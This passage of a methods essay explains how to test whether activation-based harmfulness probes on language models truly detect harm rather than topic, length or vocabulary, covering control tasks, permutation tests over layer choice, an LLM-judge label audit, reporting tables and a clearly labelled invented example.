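Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they look little like natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best classifier for this task just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

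For harmfulness probes, the larger limitation is that a text classifier can pass the same check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but the control does not rule out that a probe relies on vocabulary. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of probes for ten emotions, the real probe was right 63.6% of the time, while a probe trained on shuffled labels was right 10.6% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. A word-count classifier reached 54.6%, so vocabulary alone was enough to get most of the probe's advantage over chance.

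A random-label control is more useful if it preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from a model's hidden states. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate unchanged. On average, the real probes' AUROCs exceeded the controls' by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

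The equivalent for harmfulness is to shuffle the labels within each topic of the training data. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that requests about weapons are more often harmful than requests about cooking, but not which requests about weapons are harmful. If it scores as well as the real probe on new prompts, topic is enough to explain the real probe's score. This control is informative only when the share of harmful prompts differs between topics, which it doesn't in a balanced split.

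### A permutation test that includes the choice of layer

Researchers often try a probe at many layers and report the best result. Even useless probes can look good after such a search. With 70 prompts per class, random scores give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and only one useless probe in twenty would exceed 0.58. But if a researcher tries 64 of them and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.58 is

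1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so in practice the errors are correlated and the chance is lower. The chance is hard to calculate, but a permutation test can estimate the effect from the scores.

Zhang and colleagues applied such a test to probes that they had trained on plain prompts and transferred to rewritten ones. They read each prompt at 32 layers and two token positions, which gives 64 combinations. The test has four steps:

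1. Calculate the AUROC for every combination and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels of the test prompts, leaving the fitted probes and their scores unchanged.
3. Recalculate all 64 AUROCs with the shuffled labels and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling 200 times and count how often the highest AUROC is at least as large as the original one.

If k of the 200 shuffles match or beat the observed result, the p-value is (k + 1)/201. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which means only that no shuffle did as well as the observed result. Each shuffle repeats the search for the best layer and position, so the test accounts for the advantage of searching.

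Zhang and colleagues explain why shuffling the training labels and fitting new probes is the wrong way to test a transferred probe for significance. Their probes trained on shuffled labels gave nearly constant scores, with AUROCs very close to 0.5 on the new prompts. Almost any real probe would look significant against such a narrow range.

They also shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. This kept the original association between length and label, so a probe that used only length would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. In a split made of pairs, a researcher can instead swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs and make the same swap in all their rewrites. This preserves the balance of topics, but length differences within pairs still need a separate check.

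A low p-value shows that the scores are related to the labels more strongly than chance and the preserved features would produce. Any cue that the shuffling didn't preserve could still explain the relationship. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required a probe's AUROC to exceed a floor. They set the floor at two standard deviations above the mean AUROC in conditions where the probe should have had no content to read.

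When a probe learns from plain prompts and the test set contains disguised versions of the same prompts, the probe may recognise particular requests instead of detecting harm. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on half of the plain prompts, then compared its AUROC on rewrites of that half with its AUROC on rewrites of the other half. The amount of training data is the same for both, so the difference measures how much the probe gains from having seen the original requests.

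### A blinded check of the labels

None of these checks can show whether the labels are right. Schwarz, who had reviewed all his pairs alone, used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a second judge. He gave it each of the 900 requests once, in a fresh conversation that contained only the labeling rule and the request, so it had no access to his labels, the other request in the pair or any probe scores. It could answer harmful, harmless or uncertain.

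The judge agreed with Schwarz on 94.2% of the requests. That leaves 52 requests, of which it directly contradicted him on 18 and gave no definite label for 34. Five of these 34 were calls that the provider's system had blocked. On the 866 requests with a definite label, Cohen's kappa was 0.958. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

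Here the observed agreement is 848 out of 866, or 97.9%, and the chance agreement is about 50%.

Schwarz then recalculated his results without the disputed pairs. Dropping every pair with a direct contradiction left 432 of the 450, and also dropping pairs with an uncertain or blocked answer left 402. He had defined both filters before looking at the judge's answers.

| Largest change in any result | 432 pairs | 402 pairs |
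|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Hit rate at the transferred threshold | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| False-alarm rate at the transferred threshold | 0.014 | 0.036 |

These are the largest changes across seven classifiers and four sets of pairs. The smallest drop in AUROC from broad data to the main pairs was 0.139, about six times the largest change here, so the labels the judge disputed can't explain that drop.

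But the filters can remove only errors where the two reviewers disagree. The judge used Schwarz's own rule, so if the rule handles some kind of request badly, both may give it the same wrong label. Language models also drafted the requests, and a judge trained on similar text may share their biases. For instance, both might treat the word "authorized" as proof that a request is legitimate. Agreement would then be high despite the error.

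Reversing the order of the two requests in a pair changed at least one of the judge's answers for 49 of the 450 pairs. The record also doesn't give the judge model's dated version, so nobody can be sure of repeating the check exactly.

Schwarz states that the audit is not a second human review. A person who knows the field could question the rule itself, point out that no security analyst would phrase a request that way, or recognise a harmful use that both the drafting model and the judge missed. At one minute per request, a second reviewer would need 15 hours for all 900. A random sample would take less time and still give an estimate of how often two people disagree. The model judge can find doubtful cases quickly, but the people settling those cases should also recheck some on which it agreed.

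### What to report

An AUROC on the split is not enough, because probes with the same AUROC can fail in different ways. A useful report includes the following results:

| Result | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary prompts and on the split | Shows whether the probe works at all and how much it loses |
| Share of pairs in the right order, with ties counted separately | Removes differences between topics |
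| Hit and false-alarm rates at the transferred threshold | Show what the probe would do without recalibration |
| The same rates after recalibration on separate pairs | Show whether a new threshold would solve the problem |
| Results by topic, and by plain and disguised cell | Show where the errors occur, which an average can hide |
| Text-only, length-only and first-word baselines | Show how far simpler cues could explain the score |
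| Intervals that respect pairs and rewrites | Show which differences the data can support |

Researchers should decide in advance whether high or low probe scores mean harm, and report AUROCs below 0.5 without flipping them. They should also state how they chose the threshold. Results at a threshold chosen on the split's own test prompts show what the probe could have achieved in hindsight, not how it would have performed with a threshold set beforehand.

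To compare a probe with a baseline, researchers should put an interval around the difference between their AUROCs. They can resample the pairs, calculate both AUROCs on each resampled set and subtract one from the other. Separate intervals for the probe and the baseline can overlap even when the difference is clear, because many of the same prompts are difficult for both.

An interval covers only the sources of error that its calculation varies. For example, Schwarz computes intervals for hit and false-alarm rates with the fitted probe and its threshold held fixed, so they leave out the variation that would come from drawing a different 100 prompts to set the threshold. Tsatsos calls his intervals across XSTest groups nominal because they don't account for the overlap between his training sets.

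Results by topic need particular care when a report singles out the worst topic, because a high false-alarm rate there can arise by chance. Suppose a probe flags each harmless prompt with a probability of 50%, independently of topic, and the split has ten topics with seven harmless prompts each. At least one topic will have six or seven flagged prompts nearly half the time. A false-alarm rate of 86% (six of seven) in the worst topic would then be weak evidence that the probe does worse on that topic. Reporting the counts for every topic lets readers judge whether the worst result could be due to chance.

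### From patterns to conclusions

The table lists common patterns for a probe trained on ordinary prompts. It applies once the researcher has run the baselines and checked the labels.

| Pattern | Conclusion | Rival explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC near 1 on ordinary prompts, near 0.5 on the split | The score doesn't separate harm from innocence once the split has balanced the other cues | The probe follows topic, wording or form; the model doesn't recognise the disguised harm; unusual text or missing tokens distort the scores; many labels are wrong |
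| AUROC near 1 on ordinary prompts, well below 0.5 on the split | The score follows something that is commoner in the split's harmless prompts | Topic, alarming words, form or length; the model's inclination to refuse; a mistake in the direction of the labels |
| Good ranking, but poor hit or false-alarm rates at the transferred threshold | The score contains useful information, but the threshold doesn't carry over | A uniform shift, which recalibration can correct; differences between topics, which one threshold can't correct |
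| Probe no better than a text-only baseline | The result gives no evidence that activations add anything to the text | The two may use different information; the split may contain a strong verbal clue; the test may be too small to detect a difference |
| Probe better than the baselines on several independently built splits | The probe uses information beyond the cues that the baselines capture, and harm becomes a more plausible explanation | Refusal; a cue common to all the splits; textual patterns too complex for the baselines |

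Further tests can narrow the explanations in the last column. For the first pattern, training a new probe on part of the split can show whether the activations contain a usable signal. If the new probe succeeds and a text-only baseline trained on the same data fails, the activations contain information that the original probe missed. If both succeed, a clue in the wording may explain the new probe's score. If both fail, the harm may be too subtle for the model to detect, the layer may be wrong, or the labels may be poor.

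A score below 0.5 is a reason to examine the four cells. If plain harmful prompts score high and disguised ones score low, the disguise is responsible. If harmless prompts with alarming words score highest, the words or the topic are more likely causes. Checking whether the probe is reading refusal requires the separate tests on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A split that disguises only one class should be left out of the table, because a probe can separate the classes by detecting the disguise.

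### An invented example

The following results are invented. A researcher uses ordinary prompts to train a linear probe and choose its layer, and sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The split has 200 same-topic pairs, half plain and half with matched disguises.

| Measure | Ordinary prompts | Plain pairs | Disguised pairs | Whole split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
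| Pairs in the right order | – | 95 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 166 of 200 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 95% | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5% | 62% | 69% | 66% |

On the whole split, a word-count baseline has an AUROC of 0.55 when trained on other data and 0.70 when trained on the split itself. The length-only baseline scores 0.52 and the first-word classifier 0.53. The probe has an AUROC of 0.68 on two unrelated harmless collections. Refitting the threshold on separate pairs lowers the balanced error from 0.38 to 0.33.

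The result most closely matches the table's row for good ranking with a failed threshold, because the probe orders 83% of the pairs correctly but flags two thirds of the harmless requests. A uniform shift in scores can't be the main cause, because recalibration removes only a small part of the error. Some topics may raise the scores of both requests in a pair, which would explain why the pair ranking is better than the AUROC. The comparison of harmless collections is consistent with this, since it shows that the probe responds to differences unrelated to harm.

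The probe clearly beats the transferred word-count baseline, so the vocabulary of the ordinary training data doesn't explain its ranking. The baseline trained on the split reveals verbal clues that the review missed. The probe never trained on those clues, but they could still help it if the harmless requests use words similar in meaning to those in its harmless training prompts. A researcher can test for this by finding the most predictive words, balancing them in a new version of the split, and checking whether the probe keeps its advantage.

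The ranking is weakest on the disguised pairs. The disguise lowers the hit rate from 96% to 84% and raises the false-alarm rate from 62% to 69%. A probe that predicts refusal could show much the same decline if the model refuses fewer disguised requests, and these results don't rule that out. To check, the researcher could compare the probe's scores on disguised harmful prompts that the model refused with its scores on those the model answered, and also look at the scores of a probe on another model.

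These results would show that the probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic more often than chance, and that simple word counts from its training data don't account for this. They would not be enough to justify using the probe to refuse requests. It would also be wrong to call the probe a topic detector, because it put 166 of the 200 pairs in the right order, and a probe that responded only to topic would have managed about 100.
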